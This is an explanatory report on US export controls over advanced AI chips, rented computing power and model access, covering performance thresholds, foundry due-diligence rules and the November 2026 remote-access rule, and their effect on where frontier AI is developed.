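# Export controls and technology-transfer limits on frontier AI, and their effect on where it is developed

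## What can be controlled, and how an export control works

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending a product, software or technical knowledge to a foreign place or person. Governments have long applied such controls to weapons and to civilian goods with military uses. In October 2022, the United States applied them to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. It has revised those rules repeatedly since, and has also sought to control rented computing power and access to finished models. The concern is mostly with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of developing them. American and Chinese companies do nearly all of that work, and export controls are one of the main ways governments try to influence where it is done.

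### Where the computing power is

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips working together, so attempts to map the field usually count chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity under US control, 15% under Chinese control and 5% in the European Union. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index first published in April 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the combined US and Chinese share at 90%. Both works took their figures from the same mid-2025 dataset by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, so the later figure doesn't independently confirm the earlier ones.

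The dataset also covers only part of the world's AI computing power. Abecassis and colleagues show about 1.08 million "H100-equivalents" (computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips) for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the rest of the G7. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes around 5 million to Google alone at the end of 2025. The percentages hold only if unidentified clusters follow the same pattern as the identified ones, which is doubtful for China. Federal Reserve (2026) staff, working from Epoch's data, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because little information about China's infrastructure is public.

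Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a more recent study that uses a different method, gives similar results. It draws on customs records and finds that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. An investor newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, gives second-hand yearly figures from the same work, with a US share of 60 to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025, and 78% in the first half of 2026. If these are right, computing power became more concentrated in the United States while the controls were in force, though heavy spending by American companies could have caused that on its own. Europe is far behind, and according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), all of its major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one site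 that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

A chip's location, owner and user are separate matters. Epoch estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. This is close to the 72% located in the United States, but these are not all the same chips, since American companies often build data centres abroad. Chinese companies owned just over 5%. That estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which Epoch elsewhere puts at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000. If Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are a quarter of the world total, as Epoch says, the median would add about three percentage points to China's share.

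The ownership figure also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Customers can use many AI supercomputers remotely, so a machine's location does not determine who benefits from it (Pilz and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all of China's compute, including smuggled and rented chips, and reached roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two separate methods. It describes that estimate as reliable only to within an order of magnitude and lists remote use as one of the two largest unknowns.

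### What a government can still do after a transfer

Chips are the input that governments have found easiest to control at the outset, because copying one requires a leading-edge factory and very few of those exist. Control is harder after a sale, because chips are small, expensive and easy to resell, and the government cannot take them back. It can still change what the owner may lawfully do with them. Under the US rule of November 2026 on remote access, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need a new authorisation if the operator starts serving a restricted customer, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. A stock of chips without resupply also soon falls behind, because the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has doubled every nine months.

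A customer who rents computing power sends data and a program to the supplier's data centre and gets the results back. The supplier keeps the hardware and can end the service at any moment by closing the account, but the customer keeps the results, which can include a fully trained model. Renting is adequate for frontier work, since Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic run mostly on rented capacity. Export law has had difficulty covering it. The US rules apply to commodities, software and technology, and the responsible agency used to advise that a company selling computing capacity transfers none of these to its customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that advice, and possibly an expansion of the agency's authority.

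Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and modify the model. They are stored as a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy, and a copy works as well as the original, so a developer cannot recall weights once they are published or stolen. For this reason, many governments that want their own model start from published weights. Of the 25 national model projects in CNAS's index that disclose what they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama family. Running a large model for many users still takes a lot of chips, so a government that has lost control of the weights keeps some influence through the hardware.

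Users who access a running model through an app or a programming interface get answers but never see the weights, and the developer can end their access at any time. In June 2026, a US directive led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites this case as a demonstration that access can disappear in days, even for allies.

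That leaves know-how, which travels in papers, in conversation and in people's heads, and which no government can make people unlearn. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The count is generous because it includes a French researcher who has spent a whole career in California. It therefore gives some indication of how many people might move, but little of where the knowledge is now.

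Model access and rented computing are the easiest transfers for a supplier to withdraw, and they leave the recipient most dependent. Weights and know-how cannot be taken back once a recipient has them. A country that wants its own AI capability therefore wants the transfers that a cautious supplier has most reason to refuse.

### Why limit transfers, and why spread them

The US government has mostly justified its controls by what an adversary could do with the technology. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (2025) lists military applications, weapons development, cyber operations and mass surveillance as the misuses that the AI Diffusion Rule was meant to prevent. (That rule, of January 2025, sorted countries into tiers for chip imports. The government never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026.)

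Winter-Levy (2024) heard further arguments in dozens of interviews with officials, companies and analysts for *The AI Export Dilemma*. Supporters of tight control wanted to preserve the lead that the United States and its allies get from dominating the supply chain. They worried that a host government with physical access to a data centre could steal the model weights stored there. Some also wanted few countries in the race, arguing that each additional competitor gives the others less room to test their systems properly.

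Countries outside the leading two see a different set of risks. Abecassis and colleagues describe a choice between dependency and weakness. A state that adopts American or Chinese systems gives the supplier power to degrade the service, withhold the best capabilities or exploit the data that passes through, while a state that avoids them may fall behind economically and militarily. CNAS (2026) sees many governments hedging in case Washington changes the rules or uses their dependence as leverage, and Chatham House points to the legal risk of relying on cloud companies subject to foreign law. Even countries that trust their suppliers have a reason to want capacity spread more widely, because concentrating it in a few places leaves everyone exposed to the same war, power shortage or political decision. Spreading it would also leave less power with two governments and a handful of firms.

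Both cases have weaknesses. A country with a national data centre can still depend on Nvidia, which supplies the processors for 45% of the national infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. Winter-Levy records the objection that export controls take markets away from American firms and encourage other countries to build a rival supply chain, as may have happened with commercial satellites.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from different expectations about the technology. In Winter-Levy's account, people who expect dramatic advances within a few years lean towards control, while those who expect gradual development lean towards exporting widely. Winter-Levy also found a middle position, held by people who would release exports in return for concessions. People also disagree about whether more developers would be better. Another country at the frontier is one more competitor with a reason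 to cut corners, but it is also a check on the first two. How much weight people give each effect depends on whether they fear a careless race more than a monopoly.

### Four questions for an exporter

In the United States, the underlying statute is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A company must first establish whether the item it wants to ship is "subject to the EAR". Most goods that are subject to the EAR can still go to most places without a licence. Whether a licence is needed depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

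An export control starts with the item being exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives controlled goods a classification number. The main one for advanced AI chips is 3A090, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends on its performance. The October 2022 rule introduced controls on these chips, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) built on it.

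Licence requirements also depend on the destination, and BIS sorts countries into groups to set them. Country Group D:5 lists destinations under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules also cover countries outside that group. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that by May 2025 exporters also needed a licence to send advanced chips to most of the Middle East.

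A delivery address is weak evidence of who the end user is, so for advanced chips BIS treats a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China as a Chinese customer wherever it takes delivery. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive items under the EAR. A listed company could try to get round this by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS closed that route by extending the restrictions to any company that listed parties own by half or more, as Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) explains. About six weeks later, after trade negotiations with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the change until 9 November 2026, with the possibility of extending the suspension.

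Finally, the end use can make a licence necessary for a shipment that would not otherwise need one. The classic cases are weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. In May 2025 BIS warned that a supplier of advanced chips to a data centre that trains models for companies headquartered in China should treat this as a red flag that such an end use is possible. The November 2026 rule made providing large amounts of computing power to those companies a restricted end use in itself, in any country.

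End-use controls depend on what the exporter knows, which is their obvious weakness. A seller can check a chip's specifications but has to take the buyer's word about its future customers. BIS tries to discourage exporters from staying ignorant. Under the November 2026 rule, if a data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, that is itself a red flag, which the exporter has to resolve before shipping.

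### A chip that never touches the United States

Most AI chips are made in Taiwan, so a law that applied only to goods leaving American ports would miss most of the trade. Suppose a company in Shanghai designs an AI chip, a contract manufacturer (a "foundry") in Taiwan makes it, and a data-centre operator in Malaysia buys it. No American company is a party to the sale, but the chip can still be subject to the EAR under either of two rules.

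The de minimis rule brings a foreign-made product under the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than a set share of the product's value. It probably has no effect in this example, because a finished chip from Taiwan may contain almost no American content. It would matter more for a server that a Malaysian firm built with American chips.

The foreign direct product rule applies to certain goods that a foreign manufacturer makes directly with American technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment comes from such technology. Advanced foundries everywhere rely on American machines and design software, so the Taiwanese chip easily meets this condition. The goods must also be going to a specified destination or involve a specified kind of company. The AI Diffusion Rule would have removed that second requirement for advanced chips, making them subject to the EAR worldwide,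 but it never took practical effect.

The designer in the example is Chinese. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025), BIS considers chips in class 3A090 from designers headquartered in China likely to be subject to the EAR, wherever they are made, and thinks their production may have violated the rules. This is also a problem for the Malaysian buyer, because the EAR forbid a broad range of dealings in an item by anyone who knows that a violation has occurred, and BIS applies that prohibition to people and companies abroad.

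The foundry is in the most difficult position because it receives a design and a customer's name but may not know whom the customer is really working for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) therefore set out checks for foundries and for the companies that package and test finished chips. A month earlier, the agency's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) had added more foreign direct product rules. These controls depend on American tools remaining hard to replace. A factory that could do without those tools would fall outside the foreign direct product rule, at least as far as its tools are concerned.

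### Licences, exceptions and red lines

An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, and can get a rough idea of what to expect from the published review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. If the policy is case-by-case review, BIS weighs each application on its facts, without presuming denial.

The second policy can still be demanding. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with several conditions. For example, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent prohibited parties from using the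 chips remotely.

Some transfers that would otherwise need a licence can go ahead without one if the exporter meets the conditions of an exception in the regulations. One exception for chips, Notified Advanced Computing, requires the exporter to notify BIS first. BIS can also approve a data-centre operator in advance as a "validated end user", so that its suppliers do not have to apply separately for each delivery.

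Two further tools extend export controls beyond physical goods and published rules. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the exporting country, which the law treats as an export to that person's country. For example, an engineer in California who explains a controlled manufacturing process to a Chinese colleague in the same office has, under the law, exported it to China. An is-informed letter from BIS tells one company that specified transfers now need a licence. It is quick and requires no published rule or public comment, so other companies may not learn which transfers need a licence. The June 2026 directive to Anthropic likewise addressed a single company, and it also covered foreign nationals living in the United States.

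None of these terms describes a red line, meaning a transfer that a government says it will refuse whoever the partner is and whatever the partner offers. An applicant can in principle overcome a presumption of denial, and the government can replace it, as BIS did in January 2026 for chips that it had until then normally refused to let China have. The suspension of the 50% ownership rule after trade talks with Beijing suggests that this control, too, was negotiable. Those who want to use exports for bargaining would see nothing wrong with that, since a government cannot bargain with something it has promised never to sell. For a country deciding whether to build its AI plans on American chips, the wording of a rule is weak evidence of a red line. A refusal that the government has maintained when offered something valuable in return is better evidence.

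## Performance limits on advanced chips

A chip falls under entry 3A090 when its performance reaches certain numerical limits, which anyone can check against the manufacturer's specifications. An exporter needs a licence to send a data-centre chip that reaches these limits to any of about 45 countries, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026), or to a Chinese company anywhere. The limits therefore determine which chips Chinese companies can buy without US government approval. BIS has changed them more than once, after Nvidia had designed a chip to stay just below them.

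### Calculating a chip's performance

An AI chip spends most of its time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding each result to a running total. Engineers call one such step a multiply-accumulate and count it as two operations. The main US measure, total processing performance (TPP), is

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length

Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Manufacturers normally advertise operations rather than multiply-accumulates, so the factor of two is already in their figures and only the bit length remains to multiply by. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. With 16-bit numbers it manages about half as many operations, and the TPP comes out the same. A designer therefore can't change the result by quoting a different number format.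 (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which assumes that half of the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip. The export formula ignores this shortcut.)

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon (the "die") in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

The October 2023 rule set these limits for data-centre chips:

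| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip is covered if it matches any one row. The H100 has more than three times the TPP that the first row requires. The two rows for 3A090.b cover weaker chips. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* calls this a "gray zone", where the exporter has to notify BIS before shipping and BIS can then require a licence. The entry doesn't cover chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, unless their TPP reaches 4,800.

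Nvidia designed the H20 for China after these limits came out. It performs about 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 2,370. Its die is the same size as the H100's, so its density is about 2.9. The H20 stays out of the gray zone because its TPP is just under the third row's minimum of 2,400 and its density is below the fourth row's minimum of 3.2.

The density limit also makes compliant chips expensive. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs at least 750 square millimetres of silicon to keep its density below 3.2. The largest die that current factories can print in one exposure is about 858 square millimetres. A Chinese customer who bought H20s therefore got about 15% of the H100's computing power from the same area of advanced silicon.

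### From connection speed to density

The October 2022 rule instead applied 3A090 to chips that reached 4,800 on the same performance scale and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was aimed at clusters. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly pass intermediate results to one another, and slow connections leave the processors idle. BIS wanted to restrict chips that could be combined into a supercomputer, but not those that were fast only on their own.

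The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a designer could avoid them by making a chip that failed one. Nvidia reduced the connection speed of its A100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second, left its arithmetic performance unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. It made the H800 the same way, by cutting the H100's connection speed from 900 to 400. Both chips were legal and still good for training, since engineers can rearrange the work so that the chips communicate less. In its account of the revision, BIS (2025) wrote that it had learned of additional chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those it controlled.

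The Bureau of Industry and Security revised the test, effective 17 November 2023. It removed connection speed as a criterion, which brought the A800 and H800 under control on processing performance alone. It also added performance density to address the next workaround, in which buyers who can't get one large chip link several small ones together. A small chip can have a modest TPP, but its density will be high if it uses the latest manufacturing process. A chip with a 270-square-millimetre die, a third the size of the H100's, falls under 3A090.a at a TPP of only 1,600.

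Until December 2024, the hardware controls, including these performance limits, covered only processors and not memory, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* points out. A processor does no useful work while it waits for data, and memory has improved more slowly than processors. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) found that the 16-bit performance of the best data-centre chips had doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. The industry's main answer is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed right next to the processor.

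In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the entry as 3A090.c, on the grounds that advanced models need its capacity and bandwidth. The control covers stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which included every HBM product then in production. The practical target was China's own chip industry. A Chinese company that could make a good processor would still need HBM for it, and two South Korean firms and one American firm made nearly all of the world's supply.

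The new entry covered memory sold separately, so it did not restrict memory already inside a finished AI chip. The H20's strength was its memory bandwidth, which at about 4 terabytes a second exceeded the original H100's 3.35. Bandwidth often matters more than arithmetic when a model answers a user, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly. TPP is therefore a reasonable measure of a chip's usefulness for training but a poor one for running models. The H20 had 15% of the H100's TPP and could still compete with it at running models, though not at training them.

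The United States used a similar limit in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of whole computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations a second. From 1996, exporters could sell civilian buyers in China or Russia a computer rated up to 7,000 without a licence. The government repeatedly raised that limit as ordinary computers caught up with it, to 28,000 in 2000, 85,000 in 2001 and 190,000 in 2002. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, judged the system ineffective, partly because buyers could link many small computers into a powerful one.

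The limits on AI chips have not followed that path so far. BIS tightened them in 2023 and hasn't raised them since. At the rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, the best chip gets a little over four times faster in three years, so a fixed limit becomes stricter relative to the frontier. Supporters of the controls want this to happen. But a growing share of ordinary products will also exceed the limit, and experience from the 1990s suggests that there will then be considerable pressure to raise it. When BIS loosened its policy in 2026, it changed how it reviews licence applications and kept the limits the same.

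### The moving line for China

BIS first stopped the H20 by letter, without publishing a rule. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, connection bandwidth or a combination of the two. The 2023 limits ignore both measures, although BIS had used connection bandwidth as a test until eighteen months earlier. Nvidia disclosed the letter to investors and took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and orders that it could no longer use.

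The government reversed itself in July 2025, when Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences. In August President Trump confirmed an arrangement under which the government would receive 15% of the revenue from H20 sales in China. Later that month Nvidia told investors that no regulation had yet put the arrangement into law. Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 revenue for the quarter that ended in October. Sales were low partly because Beijing was by then discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

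In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, this time for a payment of 25%. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory and the same TPP, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts at 15,832. That is more than six times the H20's TPP and more than three times the limit in 3A090.a.

BIS did this in January 2026 by moving to case-by-case review. The H200 stayed in 3A090.a and still needs a licence, but it qualifies for this milder policy, which covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit seems to have been set with AMD's MI325X in mind, since that chip has a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, well above the limit.

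Besides staying within the volume cap, the exporter must certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they go to China. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore enter the United States first, where they incur a 25% tariff on imports of these chips. The government set this tariff instead of taking a share of each sale because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging for licence applications.

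Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled Nvidia chips from a factor of 23.6 to a factor of 3.54. Approximate TPP figures are consistent with this estimate. Nvidia's B300, at 54,000, has about 23 times the performance of an H20 and 3.4 times that of an H200. However, the H200 is not fully uncontrolled, since it still needs a licence and is subject to a volume cap. The estimate also compares single chips, so the effect on China's total computing power depends on how many arrive. In July 2026 the head of BIS described H200 exports as "minimal".

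### Whether to sell

The government's argument for selling is mostly about dependence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States wanted Chinese developers to keep using American technology, and that the H20 was only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. Developers write AI software for a particular family of chips, in Nvidia's case with tools called CUDA, and switching to another family takes time and money. The argument is that if Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia, Huawei and other Chinese chip makers will lose the customers they need to improve, and Washington will keep a supply it can threaten to cut off.

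Critics reply that China won't let itself become dependent on American chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's December 2024 rule notes that Chinese leaders have sought an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry for decades, a goal that long predates restrictions on AI chips. If Beijing will push its companies towards domestic chips anyway, American sales give those companies computing power while domestic chips are weakest, but create little lasting dependence. Beijing's discouragement of H20 purchases supports this prediction, but it also somewhat weakens the critics' case against sales, because chips that China declines to buy don't add to its computing power.

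SIA (2024), the trade association of the US chip industry, told BIS that overseas markets make up more than 80% of American semiconductor sales, and that companies need this revenue to fund the research and factories that keep them ahead. The figure covers every kind of chip and every foreign country, so it is little help in estimating the effect of losing one class of product in one market. Nvidia's H20 charge is a better guide to the cost. It was large in absolute terms, but mostly because a sudden change in policy left the company with stock it had made for a single market. The revenue argument is also weaker when chips are scarce, because a sale to China may then only replace a sale to someone else, as the certification about American orders suggests.

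The basic argument against selling is that more chips give a rival more computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in October 2022 that China was using advanced computing to improve calculations for the design and testing of weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. ChinaTalk roughly estimates China's computing power at 2.8 million H100-equivalents. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent by TPP, so 100,000 of them would add less than 4% to that total, and a million would add more than a third. The effect of sales therefore depends heavily on the volume cap, which is set as a share of US shipments and so rises whenever American companies buy more of the same chip.

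Selling finished chips also undercuts the control on memory. Each H200 contains 141 gigabytes of HBM, which BIS would normally refuse to let a Chinese chip maker buy separately, because a lack of HBM is one of the constraints on China's own AI chips. Defenders of the sales are right that memory inside an H200 does not help Huawei build a competing product, but for a developer who only wants to run a model, it makes little difference whose chip the memory is attached to.

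The dispute depends on how soon Chinese factories could supply the same computing power without American help, and on how much a lead of a few years in AI is worth. Neither side can yet show either. The terms can also change quickly. Within six months of Lutnick's defence of the H20 as the fourth-best chip, the government had agreed to allow sales of one with more than six times its performance.

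### Why a foundry must presume the worst

To apply these limits, an exporter must know what a chip can do. Nvidia knows, but a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs may not. A Chinese company that cannot buy an H200 can try to design its own chip and have a foreign foundry make it, and it has a reason to understate the chip's performance. This risk became public in October 2024, when analysts reportedly found a die made by TSMC, the leading Taiwanese foundry, inside an AI processor from Huawei, which TSMC could not lawfully supply. TSMC had stopped shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese designer whose order appeared to match the die.

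Under the October 2023 rule, BIS told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a red flag, whatever the customer said about it. BIS (2025) explains why this was too weak. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors can exceed the limits in 3A090. A customer could also order dies just below that number and have a different company package several of them into one powerful product. A foundry often can't tell from the design whether a chip exceeds the limits, because its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's files, and performance is hard to determine from a design file anyway.

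The foundry rule of January 2025 dealt with this by reversing the burden of proof. If a foundry makes a logic chip on an advanced process, broadly the "16/14-nanometre" generation or newer, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. Companies that package and test finished chips (OSATs) must presume the same. BIS chose facts that these companies can verify themselves, because a foundry knows which process it is using and can establish the transistor count with the packaging company.

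The presumption is very broad. It catches phone processors, network equipment and car chips, so BIS had to provide ways out. JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* lists three, as they stood in 2025:

- An "approved" or "authorized" designer attests that the chip is below the performance limits.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and confirms the number of transistors.
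- An approved packaging company does the packaging and confirms the number.

For the second and third, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that the finished chip must contain fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the chip has no HBM, the rule raises this limit in 2027 and again in 2029. BIS scheduled these increases in advance to try to avoid the trouble with the old supercomputer limits.

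Approved and authorized chip designers undergo different amounts of scrutiny. An approved designer has applied to BIS, and a government committee has put it on a published list. An authorized designer qualifies by location. It must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that the United States mostly regards as partners (A:1 and A:5), and it must not be located in, or have an ultimate parent in, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. It must also give the foundry information about itself and its product, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

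Until April 2026, a German company that designs a network chip and has it made in Taiwan could count as authorized based on its location and the information it supplied. Under the 2025 text, from 13 April 2026 it must also have applied for approval, and its authorized status expires 180 days after it submits the application. A designer that applied in mid-April would have lost the status in mid-October if BIS had not approved it by then. A status that began as a privilege for companies in friendly countries thus becomes a temporary one for companies waiting to join a licence list, and much depends on how fast BIS handles applications.

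### Designers after November 2026

The rule of November 2026, best known for its treatment of rented computing power, also closed the routes based on counting transistors to chip designers in certain countries. These are the countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, for which BIS already had concerns about diversion or weapons, and five new ones (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). According to National Law Review, the rule applies separately to the designer's location and its ultimate parent's headquarters, so a foundry has to check both. A start-up in Singapore with a 10-billion-transistor chip could previously rely on the foundry's count. It now generally needs to be approved or authorized, even though its chip may be far below the performance limits.

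The second change applies to chips that do belong in 3A090.a. If the designer is neither approved nor authorized, the foundry or packaging company needs a licence to send them anywhere in the world. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) highlights Israel, which has many chip designers but is outside country groups A:1 and A:5. An Israeli company can't be "authorized", so it faces immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved it.

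Whether an advanced chip needs a US export licence can depend on who designed it. If an Israeli company designs an AI chip above the limits, has it made in Taiwan and sells it to a data centre in Germany, the foundry needs a US licence to ship it. The United States claims jurisdiction because the foundry uses American tools, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that BIS kept the worldwide scope of the relevant foreign direct product rule when it rescinded the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule. Nvidia could sell the same German customer a faster chip from the same foundry without a licence, provided the data centre doesn't serve restricted customers.

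BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) presents this as "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that want to use advanced factories in third countries. A sensible reason for this oversight is that a Chinese company can set up a design firm in Singapore or Malaysia more easily than it can build a leading-edge factory. But the requirement also burdens genuine local designers. A government that supports its own chip company to reduce its dependence on Nvidia may now find that the company needs approval from Washington before any foreign foundry can deliver its product.

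Foundries and packaging companies could also lose business. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reported concern for Samsung's foundry and for Korean packaging firms, which had used the approved-packager route to handle orders from designers in third countries quickly. Samsung competes with TSMC for these customers, whose orders now involve more paperwork and a risk that the chips can't leave the factory. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and BIS is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027.

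## Remote use of computing power in third countries

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip because of the performance limits may still be able to train a model on it. For example, a Malaysian company might lawfully buy several thousand H100s for a data centre near Kuala Lumpur, then rent them to a developer in Beijing. The developer can train its model without any chip going to China. Until November 2026, lawyers generally understood US export law to allow this. BIS now requires a licence for such rentals above a certain scale, and claims that some of them were already illegal.

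### How renting stayed open

BIS first advised that computing capacity is a service outside the EAR in an opinion of January 2009. It reasoned, as quoted by WilmerHale, that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) notes that BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014 and took a similar view of hosted software. If a foreign customer ran a program on an American server, BIS saw no export as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

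In October 2023 BIS required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. The clause clearly covers a Chinese company receiving chips at its own data centre in Malaysia. Its application to chips that a Malaysian company buys to rent to a Chinese one is less clear, because the rule did not expressly address this. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, far higher than the size of their economies would suggest. Smugglers probably took some of those chips on to China, but operators had little reason to smuggle when they could apparently sell the computing power openly.

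The government first tried narrower measures. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a data-centre operator with advance approval from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have needed separate authorisation to train the most advanced models as a rented service for companies from outside a list of favoured countries. Because this condition depended on the type of model, operators could still have rented out computing power for other purposes even if the government had enforced the rule. In May 2025 BIS added a warning to its red-flag guidance for foreign companies that train models for Chinese customers. According to Mondaq, such a company could be placed on the Entity List if the model could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) reports that in June 2026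 BIS confirmed that chips destined for companies from arms-embargoed countries still needed a licence anywhere in the world. But none of these measures plainly required a licence for an ordinary commercial rental.

Congress considered a more direct solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreign persons' access over the internet to items subject to the EAR. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the bill's progress partly to a widespread view that BIS lacked this authority. The House passed the bill in mid-January 2026, by an overwhelming majority according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. It had not become law when BIS released its own rule in November, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

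### What section 744.24 requires

The main novelty of the remote access rule (RIN 0694-AK50), which also requires licences for chips going to five more countries, is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It's unusual for an agency to credit its own rule to others, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that an executive order tells agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".)

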